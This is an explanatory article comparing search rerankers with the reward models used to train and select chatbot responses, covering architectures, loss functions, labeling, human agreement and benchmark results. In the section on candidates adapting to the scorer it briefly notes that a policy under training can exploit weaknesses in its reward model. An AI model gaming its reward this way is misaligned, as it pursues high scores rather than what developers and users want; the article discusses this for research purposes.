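# What search ranking research shows about designing reward models

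## What do search rerankers and reward models have in common?

A search engine has to pick a few documents out of millions, usually in two stages. A fast method collects up to a thousand candidates. A slower, more accurate model, the reranker, then scores each candidate for relevance, or how well it meets the information need behind the query. A reward model does a similar job for chatbots. It takes a prompt and a response and scores the quality of the response. Developers usually train reward models on human judgments that one response to a prompt is better than another. They then use the scores to choose among responses or to train the language model that writes them.

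Rerankers and reward models now use nearly the same network and training objective, so what search researchers know about rerankers may also hold for reward models. Search researchers have studied ranking functions for decades, whereas Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, dates the academic literature on reward modeling to 2024.

### One query through a search engine

*MS MARCO* (Bajaj, Campos and colleagues, 2016) includes a question that someone typed into Microsoft's search engine Bing about OSAP, Ontario's student aid program: "will I qualify for osap if i'm new in Canada". Suppose the engine has to answer it from a fixed collection, or corpus, of several million short passages.

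First-stage retrieval often uses BM25, a formula that scores a document partly by which of the query's words occur in it (Trabelsi, Chen and colleagues, 2021, *Neural ranking models for document retrieval*). An index can store the word counts in advance, so BM25 can search the whole corpus quickly. But it is crude, and can score relevant passages low when they share few words with the query. For example, one relevant passage for the OSAP question lists who is eligible (Canadian citizens, permanent residents and protected persons) but has almost no words in common with the question.

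Nogueira and Cho (2019), in *Passage Re-ranking with BERT*, used BERT, a pretrained transformer, to rerank the 1,000 passages that BM25 ranked highest for each query. They gave BERT the query joined to one passage at a time, and it returned a probability that the passage was relevant. They then sorted the passages by that probability. They measured the result by the reciprocal rank of the first relevant passage (1 for first place, 1/2 for second, 0 below tenth), averaged over queries and multiplied by 100. BM25 alone scored 16.7 on the development queries, and the largest BERT reranker scored 36.5. A reranker's score is limited because it cannot recover a relevant passage that BM25 left out of the 1,000.

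### One prompt through a reward model

Lambert gives the example prompt "Help, I have to give a presentation tomorrow and I'm panicking". A language model samples its words partly at random, so it can produce many responses to this prompt. One might bluntly advise practice and sleep, and another might sympathize first and then suggest a single run-through.

In best-of-N, the system generates N responses to the prompt, say 16. The reward model scores each one together with the prompt, and the user gets the response with the highest score. The language model itself doesn't change, and all the extra computation happens at the time of use. Lambert notes that the "Pro" tiers of chat products often rely on related techniques.

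The other use is to train the language model itself, called the policy in this role. The policy generates responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more probable. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, sampled four responses per prompt and subtracted the group's mean score from each response's score. If the scores are 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, the mean is 1 and the differences are +1, 0, −0.5 and −0.5. After a further rescaling, these differences determine how strongly the algorithm raises or lowers each response's probability. The loop then repeats with the updated policy.

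Left alone, this loop can carry the policy a long way from ordinary text. Developers therefore keep a frozen copy of the original policy as a reference and charge a penalty for moving away from it. The training goal is to maximize the average of

r(x, y) − β · log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

where x is the prompt, y the response, r the reward model's score, π and π_ref the probabilities that the current and the frozen policy give to the response, and β a small constant. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two policies. With β at 0.02, a response whose log-probability has risen by 50 above the reference loses one point of reward.

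Best-of-N depends only on which response scores highest. Policy training also depends on the size of the scores, which seldom matters when reranking search results.

### The same network with one number at the end

Search engines compare a query with a document in two main ways. A bi-encoder turns each text into a vector separately and multiplies the vectors:

s(q, d) = E(q) · F(d)

Here E is the network that encodes the query and F the network that encodes the document. A cross-encoder puts both texts through one network T as a single input and applies a layer of learned weights w to the resulting vector:

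s(q, d) = w · T(q, d)

A cross-encoder needs much more computation per query than a bi-encoder. With a bi-encoder, the engine can compute F(d) for every document before any query arrives, and a new query then takes one pass through E plus a dot product per document. A cross-encoder can't compute its scores in advance, because T(q, d) depends on the query, so a thousand candidates take a thousand passes. But it lets every word of the document interact with every word of the query inside the network. That is why bi-encoders usually serve as retrievers and cross-encoders as rerankers. The same designs were already used to score both documents and conversational replies in 2019, when *Poly-encoders* (Humeau, Shuster and colleagues) compared them on one search task and three dialogue tasks, in which the model had to pick the right next utterance from a list.

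The standard reward model is a cross-encoder. It takes the prompt and response as one text, runs them through a pretrained language model, and multiplies the final vector by a layer of weights to get a score. Tamber and colleagues built a reranker from Qwen3-0.6B and a reward model from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. In both, they replaced the layer that predicts the next word with a new linear layer that outputs one number.

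Rerankers and reward models can differ in where the vector comes from. Nogueira and Cho used BERT's vector for a special marker at the start of the input, which works because BERT lets every position draw on the whole text. Most reward models start from a language model that processes text from left to right, where only the last position can draw on the entire response, so the score usually comes from there. Newer rerankers, built on the same left-to-right models, can also use the last position.

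*A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) divides reward models into three kinds. Explicit models have an added scoring layer, generative models write out a verdict, and implicit models derive a score from the probabilities that a language model assigns to the response. Explicit models are the most similar to rerankers.

### The same loss with a shorter list

The training data for a reward model typically consist of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. To learn from such pairs, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that A beats B depends only on the difference between their scores:

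P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If the chosen response scores 2 and the rejected one scores 1, the probability assigned to the human's choice is 1 / (1 + exp(−1)) = 0.731. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, here 0.313. Training lowers the loss by raising the chosen score and lowering the rejected one, in proportion to the probability of the opposite choice, 1 − 0.731 = 0.269. Once the gap between the scores reaches five points, that probability is under 0.007, and the pair has almost no further influence on training. Adding the same constant to both scores does not change the probability or the loss.

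Rerankers often learn from longer lists, with one relevant document and several irrelevant ones. The softmax loss turns the scores of the whole list into probabilities and takes the negative logarithm of the relevant document's share:

P(relevant document first) = exp(s₁) / ( exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ) )

where s₁ is the relevant document's score. With only two documents in the list, dividing top and bottom by exp(s₁) leaves 1 / (1 + exp(−(s₁ − s₂))), which is the Bradley-Terry formula. The numbers agree too: exp(2) / (exp(2) + exp(1)) = 7.389 / 10.107 = 0.731.

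The usual reward model loss is the reranker's softmax loss on a list of two. Tamber and colleagues trained their models with this loss, using one relevant and seven irrelevant passages per query for the reranker and one chosen and one rejected response per prompt for the reward model. A longer list makes the loss more demanding. If the relevant passage scores 2 and the other seven each score 1, its probability is 0.280 and the loss is 1.27, four times the loss for a pair with the same one-point margin. Search researchers have tried many other losses. For example, Nogueira and Cho's first BERT reranker judged each passage separately.

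### Training data and measures of success

The structure of the training data explains much of the difference in list length. Rerankers usually train on MS MARCO, which *QueStER* (2025) calls the dataset most often used to train search models. Bajaj and colleagues assembled it from 1,010,916 questions in Bing's logs and 8,841,823 web passages. For each question, human editors received about ten passages that Bing had retrieved, wrote an answer, and marked the passages they had used. *QueStER* attributes the labels to user clicks, but Bajaj and colleagues describe editors. A decade later, *Data Curation and Model Souping* (2026) used MS MARCO's 501,233 training queries to build a ranker from Qwen3-0.6B.

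Editors marked an average of one passage per search query as containing the answer. The other passages BM25 retrieves for that query can serve as negative examples, so long lists need no extra labeling. Some of these negatives do contain the answer, because the editors did not have to mark every passage that did. In a preference dataset, people have judged both responses, but there is often no third response to add to the list.

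Testing requires finer labels. For some MS MARCO queries, assessors at TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations, graded passages from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a full answer). The usual measure for such grades is nDCG@10 (normalized discounted cumulative gain over the top ten places). Each passage in the top ten contributes its grade divided by log₂(rank + 1), so a grade counts in full in first place, 63% in second and 29% in tenth. Dividing the total by the total for the best possible order gives a score between 0 and 1.

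Suppose a query has one passage with grade 3, one with grade 2, and otherwise only zeros. The best order scores 3 + 2/1.585 = 4.26. If the reranker swaps the two good passages, the order scores 2 + 3/1.585 = 3.89, and nDCG@10 is 3.89 / 4.26 = 0.91. If the grade 2 passage is first and the grade 3 passage falls to tenth place, nDCG@10 is 0.67, and if it falls to eleventh, 0.47. Some implementations use 2 to the power of the grade, minus 1, instead of the grade, so misplacing the best passage lowers nDCG@10 more, and the swap gives 0.83.

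Researchers mostly test reward models by pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the chosen response gets the higher score. Guessing yields 50%. Every pair counts equally, whether the responses are good or bad, so accuracy can overstate how well a model will do at best-of-N. For example, if the true order of four responses is A, B, C, D and a reward model ranks them B, A, C, D, it gets five of the six pairs right (83%), but best-of-N returns B instead of A.

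### How far the correspondence goes

*LLM Alignment as Retriever Optimization* (Jin, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) develops these similarities into a systematic mapping between search and alignment, which means training a language model to behave the way people want.

| Search | Alignment |
|---|---|
| Query | Prompt |
| Document | Response |
| Corpus | All possible responses up to a maximum length |
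| Retriever | Policy |
| Reranker | Reward model |
| Retrieval followed by reranking | Best-of-N |
| Training the retriever on the reranker's output | Training the policy on the reward model's scores |

The mapping explains why best-of-N helps when the policy's candidates include a good response other than its most likely one. Jin and colleagues found that the language model Mistral 7B solved 47% of grade-school math problems with its most likely answer, but had at least one correct answer among 100 samples for 95% of them. They also used the mapping to design a new way of training policies.

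Rerankers and reward models are closely related, since they use the same network and their losses differ only in the length of the list. Retrievers and policies are much less closely related. Jin and colleagues link them because a language model, at each step, takes the dot product of a vector for the text so far and a vector for every token (word or word fragment) in its vocabulary, much as a bi-encoder does with a query and documents. But each step retrieves only one token, which then becomes part of the text so far, so the policy never compares the prompt with a finished vector for a whole response, as a bi-encoder compares a query with a vector for a whole document.

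Reward models, unlike search rerankers, have no fixed corpus of candidates. MS MARCO has 8.8 million passages, and a search engine can index them all. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 possible responses of 100 tokens, far too many to list or label. The policy samples from this space, so the same prompt can yield different candidates on every run, and the candidates also depend on the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is. Training the policy shifts the whole distribution of candidates toward responses the reward model scores highly. Passages in a search index don't normally change in response to the reranker, although spammers do rewrite theirs to rank higher.

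These gaps matter less for designing reward models than for designing policies, because the lessons from rerankers rely on the close link between rerankers and reward models. But one difference that Jin and colleagues raise does affect reward models directly. A reranker and a retriever both estimate how well a passage matches a query, and the reranker is just more accurate. A reward model may add information that the policy's earlier training data did not contain, such as a preference about style or a judgment about safety.

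## Where do relevance and preference differ?

Search researchers usually have people grade one document at a time, while developers of reward models have people choose between two responses. Most of a reranker's candidates don't answer the query, whereas a policy writes every response to the prompt, so even the weak ones are usually on topic. People who choose between responses weigh correctness, style, length and safety all at once. A finding about rerankers should carry over to reward models only where it doesn't depend on these differences.

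### Grading one document or comparing two

TREC's relevance grades, which run from 0 to 3, are typical. *Overview of the TREC 2023 Deep Learning Track* (Craswell, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) explains that a 2 meant the answer was unclear or buried in other material, and a 1 meant the passage seemed related to the query but didn't answer it. The assessors never had to say which of two passages with the same grade was better.

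People find such grades hard to apply consistently. In *Here or There*, Carterette, Bennett and colleagues (2008) asked six Microsoft employees with experience judging web pages to assess search results for 51 queries. The assessors graded each page on a five-point scale from Bad to Perfect for some queries, and chose between two pages shown side by side for others. When one assessor graded a page Good, another graded it Good only 29% of the time and Fair 35% of the time. In the side-by-side comparisons, a second assessor agreed with the first about 76% of the time.

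For a fairer contrast, Carterette and colleagues converted the grades into preferences, breaking ties with a coin flip. Agreement was then about 66%. The coin flip assumes that two people would agree on only half of the tied pairs. Direct comparison still produced higher agreement if that figure was below about 70%, but not if it was above 80%.

Comparisons were also faster, at a median of 2.87 seconds against 6.33 for a grade. But 15 pages make 105 pairs, so comparing every pair would take about 300 seconds, while grading every page would take about 95. The researchers cut the number of comparisons to about 40 by assuming that choices are consistent and dropping bad pages early. Comparing then takes about 115 seconds, only about 20 seconds longer than grading.

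### Distinctions within the top grade

Grades also fail to distinguish among the best results, which is where good systems differ. *Assessing top-k preferences* (Clarke, Vtyurina and Smucker, 2020) started from data in which 55 passages had the top grade for the question "What foods contain high levels of iron?" One lists nine kinds of food, while another is about broccolini and mentions iron among several other nutrients.

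To separate such passages, Clarke and colleagues paid crowdworkers to choose the one that "best answers the question". They told workers to break ties by picking the passage with less extraneous material or, if that didn't settle it, better formatting. They covered 173 questions, after using the existing grades to narrow the candidates. The 15,349 judgments increased the original grading effort by about half and cost just under $3,900.

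They then scored 42 search systems by how closely each one's ranking matched an ideal ranking. When the ideal ranking was based on grades alone, 71.0% of the pairs of systems differed significantly. Placing the five preferred passages at the top of the ideal ranking raised that to 76.5%. One system with a BERT reranker beat a traditional system by 15% on nDCG@3, a gap that could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.11). On the new measure with preferences, the gap was 97% and very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.000001).

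MS MARCO has a related problem, because it typically labels only one passage per query, and that passage may not be the best. Arabzadeh, Vtyurina and colleagues (2021), in *Shallow pooling for sparse labels*, ran a BERT-based ranker on 6,980 queries. The ranker's top passage differed from the labeled one for 5,112 of them. Crowdworkers who saw the two passages side by side preferred the ranker's for 58.6% of those 5,112 queries.

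The researchers next used comparisons to choose new best passages for 500 queries. A ranker that always put the original labeled passage first would have a mean reciprocal rank of 0.33 on the new labels, lower than 12 of the 16 systems tested. This test favors some of those systems because the candidates came from their own top passages. But the 58.6% result doesn't depend on that choice of candidates, and it suggests that a ranker can lose points on MS MARCO for finding a better answer.

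Search researchers added comparisons between candidates once rankers had become good enough that the top ones were all relevant. Reward models face this situation from the start, so the closest search evidence for them comes from tests that distinguish one good passage from another. There are far fewer of these than tests that use ordinary relevance grades.

### Mostly bad candidates, or mostly passable ones

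Craswell and colleagues report that the average query in the TREC 2023 track had 272 judged passages. About 169 (62%) were irrelevant, 53 were related but didn't answer the query, 28 had some answer, and 22 had the exact answer. Each of these passages had ranked in the top ten for at least one system, so the irrelevant share of the whole corpus of 138 million passages must be far higher.

Suppose instead that a policy writes 16 responses to the person who is panicking about tomorrow's presentation. All 16 are probably about presentations and nerves, but they differ in tone, in how much advice they give, and in whether that advice is sound.

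A reranker can gain many points of nDCG@10 just by moving off-topic passages out of the top ten. A reward model can seldom improve this way, because the responses it compares are usually all on topic. If one reranker design beats another mainly by rejecting irrelevant passages, its advantage may disappear when every candidate is on topic. An average score over a mix of relevant and irrelevant candidates doesn't show whether a design is better at rejecting the irrelevant ones or at ordering the relevant ones.

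### What goes into a preference

Relevance covers more than topic. The guidelines in Carterette and colleagues' study also covered how easily a reader could find the relevant content and whether the site was trustworthy. Preference is broader still. A prompt for judging responses in *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) lists relevance as one of six factors, along with helpfulness, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. Safety can also conflict with relevance. Clear instructions for making a weapon are highly relevant to a request for them, but most developers would want the reward model to score a refusal higher.

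When responses differ in several qualities, two people can disagree because they perceive those qualities differently or because they prioritize them differently. *JudgeProfile* (2026), a study of language models as judges, makes this distinction. Suppose one response has more concrete detail and the other admits more uncertainty. Two judges may disagree about which response is more detailed, or they may agree on that but disagree about whether detail matters more than candor. Reading the text more carefully can correct a mistake in perception, but it can't settle priorities unless the prompt gives some clue to what the user wants.

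In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) tested how well reward models use such clues. They took prompts about chat, writing, reasoning and safety from existing datasets, and had language models write four responses to each in clearly different styles. The styles varied in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure, with five levels of each. Another model was then given all four responses and wrote a new prompt for each one, designed to make that response the best fit. For a question about the meaning of "armed robbery", one new prompt requested a precise legal definition, to suit a terse and formal response, and another requested an explanation for teenagers at a community safety workshop, to suit a casual and wordy one.

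Each new prompt also had two paraphrases. The benchmark has 1,097 sets of four responses, with 12 prompts per set. For math and code, Zhou and Li checked that the answers were correct, so that only style should decide the choice between responses.

They tested 24 reward model configurations, measuring pairwise accuracy, best-of-four accuracy and consistency. Best-of-four accuracy requires the intended response to beat all three others. Consistency is the share of cases in which all three phrasings of a prompt led to the same ranking of the four responses. The table gives their results for the best explicit reward model and several language models used as judges, along with the rates that random ranking would produce.

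| Model and method | Pairwise accuracy | Best-of-four accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, explicit reward model | 69.97% | 49.16% | 57.95% |
| Qwen3-235B, ranking all four together | 69.77% | 49.27% | 16.34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, ranking all four together | 67.83% | 46.75% | 10.08% |
| Qwen3-235B, scoring each separately | 58.08% | 34.61% | 40.01% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, scoring each separately | 52.51% | 29.15% | 42.26% |
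| Random ranking | 50% | 25% | 0.17% |

Even the best models picked the wrong response about half the time. Skywork's 8-billion-parameter reward model was as accurate as the far larger Qwen3-235B and much less sensitive to paraphrase. With Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B as the base model, an explicit reward model reached 62.68% pairwise accuracy, compared with 55.38% for an implicit one.

Differences in taste don't explain these errors well, because each prompt was written to point to one response. *RMGAP* resembles search in that respect, since the prompt works like a detailed query and the model has to find the text that fits it. The best reward model did worst on reasoning, where it ranked 65.85% of pairs correctly, compared with 73.10% for chat. Zhou and Li suggest that a correct derivation leaves less room for style, so the responses are harder to tell apart.

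Language models wrote both the responses and the tailored prompts in *RMGAP*, and people inspected only a fifth of the sets. Real users may express their wishes more vaguely, or not at all. *RMGAP* also leaves out harder conflicts, such as those between safety and helpfulness. Still, it shows that a reward model can recognize generally good responses well but be poor at judging which response fits a particular request.

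### How much people agree

Published agreement rates for relevance and preference use different scales, so it is hard to use them to establish the common claim that people disagree more about preference.

Search researchers often report overlap, which is the number of documents that both assessors call relevant divided by the number that at least one calls relevant. Suppose two assessors judge the same 100 documents and each marks ten as relevant, with six in common. Their overlap is 6/14, or 0.43, even though they agree on 92 of the 100 documents. Overlaps for several older test collections run from about 0.3 to 0.5. These figures can't be compared directly with 76% agreement on pairs, because the two measure different things.

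Agreement also depends on how close the candidates are in quality. The 76% comes from web pages of varied quality. When Clarke and colleagues chose the best passage for each question from pools averaging 15 good candidates, their choice matched the crowdworkers' for only 36% of the questions, though it was in the crowd's top five for 82%. The two groups seemed to have different priorities even though both were judging search results, with the crowdworkers liking direct answers more and long passages less.

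Language models also agree less with human grades when the documents are closer in relevance. In *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods* (2025), a model that compared two documents agreed with the order of the human grades 91% of the time when the grades were far apart and 71% of the time when they were closer. A fair test of whether preference causes more disagreement than relevance would need pairs of responses that are as closely matched as the pairs of documents, and the same measure of agreement for both.

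Disagreement limits how accurate a scorer can appear. Suppose that a share p of people would choose the more popular candidate in every pair. Two random people then agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

If two labelers agree 76% of the time, each picks the more popular response about 86% of the time. A model that always predicted the popular response would therefore match one labeler's choices only about 86% of the time, or less if some pairs are harder than others. An accuracy of 80% on such data might be close to the best a reward model can achieve.

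In search, disagreement over single documents has little effect on comparisons between systems. Voorhees (1998) found that rankings of search systems based on different assessors' judgments correlated very highly, even though the judgments themselves differed substantially. One assessor may judge a document harshly, but over many queries this affects all the systems about equally.

Changing the question assessors were asked had a bigger effect than changing the assessors. When Arabzadeh and colleagues replaced MS MARCO's original labels with the passages that people preferred, the order of the leading systems changed markedly, and the system that had scored highest on the 500 queries fell behind six others. So a reward model benchmark might rank models the same way with different annotators, yet give a different winner if its instructions changed from "more accurate" to "better". Stable average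 scores also don't help a user who receives a wrong response. Label noise affects training too, which is a separate problem from testing.

### Preferences that form a cycle

A set of grades always produces a consistent order, because if A has a higher grade than B and B has a higher grade than C, A must have a higher grade than C. Comparisons may not, because someone can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

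Individual assessors rarely have circular preferences among search results, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Carterette and colleagues found that choices were consistent for over 99% of the triplets of pages they checked. But Arabzadeh and colleagues, who pooled judgments from many crowdworkers, couldn't name a single best passage for 46 of their 500 queries because three passages formed a cycle. The two results aren't directly comparable, since one counts triplets and the other counts queries. Crowdworker error could also account for some of the cycles.

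Cycles can appear in pooled data even if nobody makes a mistake. Suppose three people rank three responses as follows:

- The first person prefers A to B and B to C.
- The second prefers B to C and C to A.
- The third prefers C to A and A to B.

When two of three people prefer response A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, a Bradley-Terry reward model can't reproduce the pattern because it gives each response one score. Its best fit gives all three responses the same score and predicts 50% for every pair, although the true rate is 67%. More data from the same people would not improve the fit.

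A reranker that gives each document one score has the same limit. Search researchers run into it less often because they usually train and test on grades, which can't form cycles. The practical risk for reward models depends on how often preferences between responses form cycles. If cycles arise because users want different things, one remedy is to give the model more information about the user, so that it isn't averaging over everyone.

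### Candidates that adapt to the scorer

Besides spammers who rewrite their own pages, search engines face attackers who plant new passages in the corpus, for instance to spread advertising or misinformation. Tamber and colleagues compare this with policy training, where the policy itself can act as the adversary and exploit weaknesses in the reward model.

An attacker on a search engine changes a small part of a large corpus, whereas training a policy against a reward model can change every candidate. A test on a fixed list of candidates therefore predicts a reranker's future performance better than a reward model's. This difference is smaller for best-of-N with an unchanged policy, although a large N still favors responses whose scores are mistakenly high (overoptimization).

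### Relevant documents that don't help

Search researchers have also found limits to relevance, because many search results now go to a language model instead of a person. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the model uses the results to write an answer. Five relevant documents may be a bad set for this purpose if they repeat each other, contradict each other or all leave out the same fact.

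Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Relevance-Centric Retrieval*, point out that such a set can still have a perfect nDCG@5. They wrote roughly 28,000 criteria tied to specific questions, covering nine qualities such as redundancy, conflict and completeness. A language model then used these criteria to grade the documents chosen by 12 rerankers. On questions that need facts from several documents, the best reranker earned 45.85% of the available points. The rerankers' scores had a correlation of 0.92 with the quality of the final answers.

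Much of this concerns how documents work together, and that part doesn't transfer to reward models. Best-of-N shows the user one response, so it doesn't matter if the rejected ones repeat or contradict it.

A smaller experiment is closer to the reward model's problem, since it varied what the reranker valued in each document. LeVine and Varjavand (2025), in *Relevance Isn't All You Need*, tested rerankers on 107 technical questions about AI papers. Rerankers that looked only at relevance supplied a larger share of relevant text than a system with no reranker, but the final answers were worse. The researchers then had a language model rate each document's relevance from 0 to 10 and five other properties from 0 to 5: depth, diversity of perspectives, clarity, authority and recency. They combined the ratings as

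score = relevance + 0.5 × (sum of the other five ratings)

A document that gets 9 for relevance and 1 for every other criterion scores 11.5, so it ranks below one that gets 7 for relevance and 4 for every other criterion, which scores 17. This formula improved both the relevance of the selected text and the quality of the answers. The evidence is thin, since it comes from one set of questions with GPT-4 as the judge, and the weight of 0.5 was not tuned.

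Another approach is to train the reranker on the quality of the final answer. In *Optimizing RAG Rerankers with LLM Feedback via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the reranker selects documents, a language model answers from them, and the reranker is rewarded according to how well that answer matches a reference answer. The reranker then acts as a policy, and its scores estimate usefulness instead of relevance. Findings from rerankers trained this way may be more informative about reward models than findings from MS MARCO labels, at least where there is a correct answer to check against.

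### Using one model for the other's job

The most direct way to measure the gap between relevance and preference would be to use a reward model trained on human preferences to rerank search results, and a search reranker to choose among chatbot responses. Searches of recent papers turned up no test of either kind, though some experiments come close.

*Test-Time Optimization of Query Embeddings with Ranking Aware Reward Maximization* (Chen and Wu, 2026) compares a specialized reranker with general language models as sources of ranking rewards. Each model scored the top ten documents that a first-stage retriever returned for each query, and Chen and Wu reordered the documents by score. They did this for five retrievers on 15 retrieval tasks. Without reordering, the average nDCG@10 was 53.84 out of 100. Qwen3-Reranker-4B raised it by 3.25 points, Gemini 3.1 Pro by 2.73 and Gemini 3.5 Flash by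 2.10. Two general Qwen models lowered it, the 30-billion-parameter model by 3.32 points and the 8-billion-parameter model by 4.87.

The 4-billion-parameter reranker scored 8 points higher than a general model from the same family with twice as many parameters. Training for the task clearly helped, although the best general model came within about half a point of the reranker. The scoring method may explain some of the difference. The reranker's score was a probability, which can separate documents finely, while the general models graded documents from 0 to 5, which makes ties likely. All these scorers judge relevance, although Chen and Wu call them "reward models", so the result doesn't show how a model trained on human preferences would do.

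*Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (2026) uses rerankers as judges, but again for relevance. The adapted rerankers did better than UMBRELA, an established language model judge, in about 40% to 50% of cases. They also tended to favor results from rerankers in their own model family. *UniRank* (2026) does the reverse, using a Bradley-Terry reward model to improve a reranker. For a hard negative, the "preferred response" is the correct label, "no", and the rejected one is "yes". This shows that the reward model's training method works on relevance labels without involving human taste.

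A useful experiment would test a search reranker on two kinds of response pairs. In one, as in *RMGAP*, the prompt would make clear what the user wants. In the other, people would choose between responses to ordinary, brief prompts. If the reranker did well only on the first kind, it would lack knowledge of what people want but don't say, which relevance labels can't supply. If it failed on both, it would be more likely that search training had taught it to reject off-topic text but not to choose among good answers, and harder training examples might fix that.

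## Does scoring the prompt and response together generalize better?

In search, models that process a query and a document together usually rank unfamiliar kinds of text better than models that encode the two separately. The common reward model designs all process the prompt and response together, so this finding doesn't help in choosing between them. They differ in how they turn the network's output into a score, and that choice has large effects that the search findings don't predict.

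### What a dot product can lose

Take two documents, "The box is locked" and "The box is unlocked". A bi-encoder has to turn each one into a vector before any query arrives. Both are about a box, so the vectors will probably be very similar. Suppose they have two components, one for the topic and one for whether the box opens:

- locked: (1.00, −0.05)
- unlocked: (0.98, 0.05)

If the query "Which box needs a key?" becomes (1, −0.1), the locked box scores 1.005 and the unlocked box 0.975, which is the right order. If "Which box opens without a key?" becomes (1, 0.1), the scores are 0.995 and 0.985, so the locked box still scores higher, which is wrong. A trivial difference in the first component outweighs the relevant difference in the second. A better encoder could make the second component larger, but it would have to do the same for every other detail a future query might ask about.

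A cross-encoder avoids this problem through attention, which updates each word's vector with information from the other words. The vector for "unlocked" can include information from "without a key" before the network computes a score.

*NevIR* (2023) tests models on pairs of documents that differ only in a negation. Each pair comes with two queries, one for each document, and a model has to rank the right document first for both. Random ranking therefore scores 25%, and a model that ranks the same document first both times scores zero. In the original tests, cross-encoders scored slightly above chance and every other design scored below it.

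*Reproducing NevIR* (van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues, 2025) repeated the tests with newer models. All but one of the bi-encoders scored between 6.5% and 22.6%, and the cross-encoders scored between 24.9% and 65.2%. When both types were built on the same language model, Llama 2, the bi-encoder scored 13.0% and the cross-encoder scored 31.6%.

Architecture is only part of the explanation, though. The best cross-encoder had just 278 million parameters, and the researchers suspect its training data contained more or better examples of negation. One bi-encoder, GritLM, scored 39.0%, higher than several cross-encoders.

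The researchers also trained one model of each type on *NevIR* and tested it on a second dataset, whose queries exclude something, such as "What other flowers besides tulips grow in the Netherlands?" They then did the reverse. Only the cross-encoder improved on the dataset it hadn't trained on. They attribute this partly to the cross-encoder's size, but a far larger language model that ranked the documents together didn't improve either. Processing the texts together may make this generalization possible, but doesn't guarantee it.

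### Too few dimensions, or too hard to learn?

Bi-encoders fall short perhaps because their vectors are too small to represent all the distinctions that queries require, or because training doesn't find the right vectors even though they exist.

Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) proved a limit of the first kind in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*. Suppose that a corpus has n documents, and that for every possible set of k documents there must be some query that ranks those k above all the rest, by a score gap of at least 2γ. If all vectors have length 1, the number of dimensions d must satisfy

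d ≥ ln(number of possible sets) / ln(1 + 1/γ)

With a million documents and γ = 0.1, sets of 100 need at least 425 dimensions and sets of 1,000 need at least 3,296. The largest vectors used in research have about 4,096 dimensions. Weller and colleagues recommend more expressive designs, including cross-encoders, for systems that must handle any query.

However, only a tiny fraction of the possible sets of documents are the right results for a real query. In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) measured how much this limit matters on 20 search datasets. They kept the document vectors fixed and searched directly for the best vector for each query. On nearly every dataset, these vectors retrieved more than 95% of the relevant documents, while trained query encoders rarely retrieved more than half.

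The encoders did well on their training queries but poorly on new ones. On BRIGHT, a benchmark where matching questions to documents takes reasoning, a 4-billion-parameter bi-encoder found 98.2% of the relevant documents for training queries and 24.5% for new ones. On LIMIT, a simple artificial dataset that Weller and colleagues designed to be hard for bi-encoders, the same model scored 100% on training queries and 6.8% on new ones. A late-interaction model, which keeps a separate vector for every token and matches query tokens to document tokens, scored 99.8% on the new LIMIT queries.

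Wikum and colleagues also constructed a search task that a small network can solve perfectly, but that a broad class of training methods needs exponentially many steps to learn. Their experiments didn't include a cross-encoder, so they show a weakness of bi-encoders but not that cross-encoders fix it. This difficulty of learning is more relevant to reward models than the difficulty of picking out arbitrary sets from millions of candidates, because a reward model scores only a handful of responses at a time.

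### Cross-encoders on unfamiliar text

*In Defense of Cross-Encoders for Zero-Shot Retrieval* (Rosa, Bonifacio and colleagues, 2022) is the classic comparison of the two designs across model sizes. Rosa and colleagues tested models trained on MS MARCO, both on MS MARCO itself and on BEIR, a collection of 18 datasets from areas such as medicine and finance. The table gives mean reciprocal rank for MS MARCO and average nDCG@10 for the other datasets, both multiplied by 100.

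| Model | Type | Parameters | MS MARCO | BEIR average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | word matching | none | 18.7 | 43.2 |
| monoT5 | cross-encoder | 60 million | 35.6 | 42.5 |
| monoT5 | cross-encoder | 220 million | 38.1 | 47.8 |
| monoT5 | cross-encoder | 3 billion | 39.8 | 53.2 |
| GTR | bi-encoder | 1.24 billion | 38.5 | 45.3 |
| GTR | bi-encoder | 4.8 billion | 38.8 | 45.8 |
| SGPT | bi-encoder | 2.7 billion | 32.8 | 45.3 |
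| SGPT | bi-encoder | 5.8 billion | 33.5 | 49.0 |

Increasing the cross-encoder's size from 220 million to 3 billion parameters raised its score by 1.7 points on MS MARCO and 5.4 on BEIR. The largest cross-encoder beat the best bi-encoder by 4.2 points on BEIR, with about half as many parameters. The closest comparison is between the cross-encoder, monoT5, and the bi-encoder GTR, because both use the language model T5. Their largest versions were a point apart on MS MARCO but 7.4 points apart on BEIR. Some of the BEIR gap may come from GTR's vectors, which have 768 dimensions regardless of model size.

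The comparison could also favor cross-encoders because they only reranked BM25's top 1,000 documents, while the bi-encoders searched the whole corpus. A second test suggests that this isn't the main reason they scored higher. When the 220-million-parameter cross-encoder reranked the top 1,000 documents from a 335-million-parameter GTR on eight of the datasets, it averaged 49.6, the same as with BM25's candidates. GTR's own ranking was only slightly better than BM25's 44.1.

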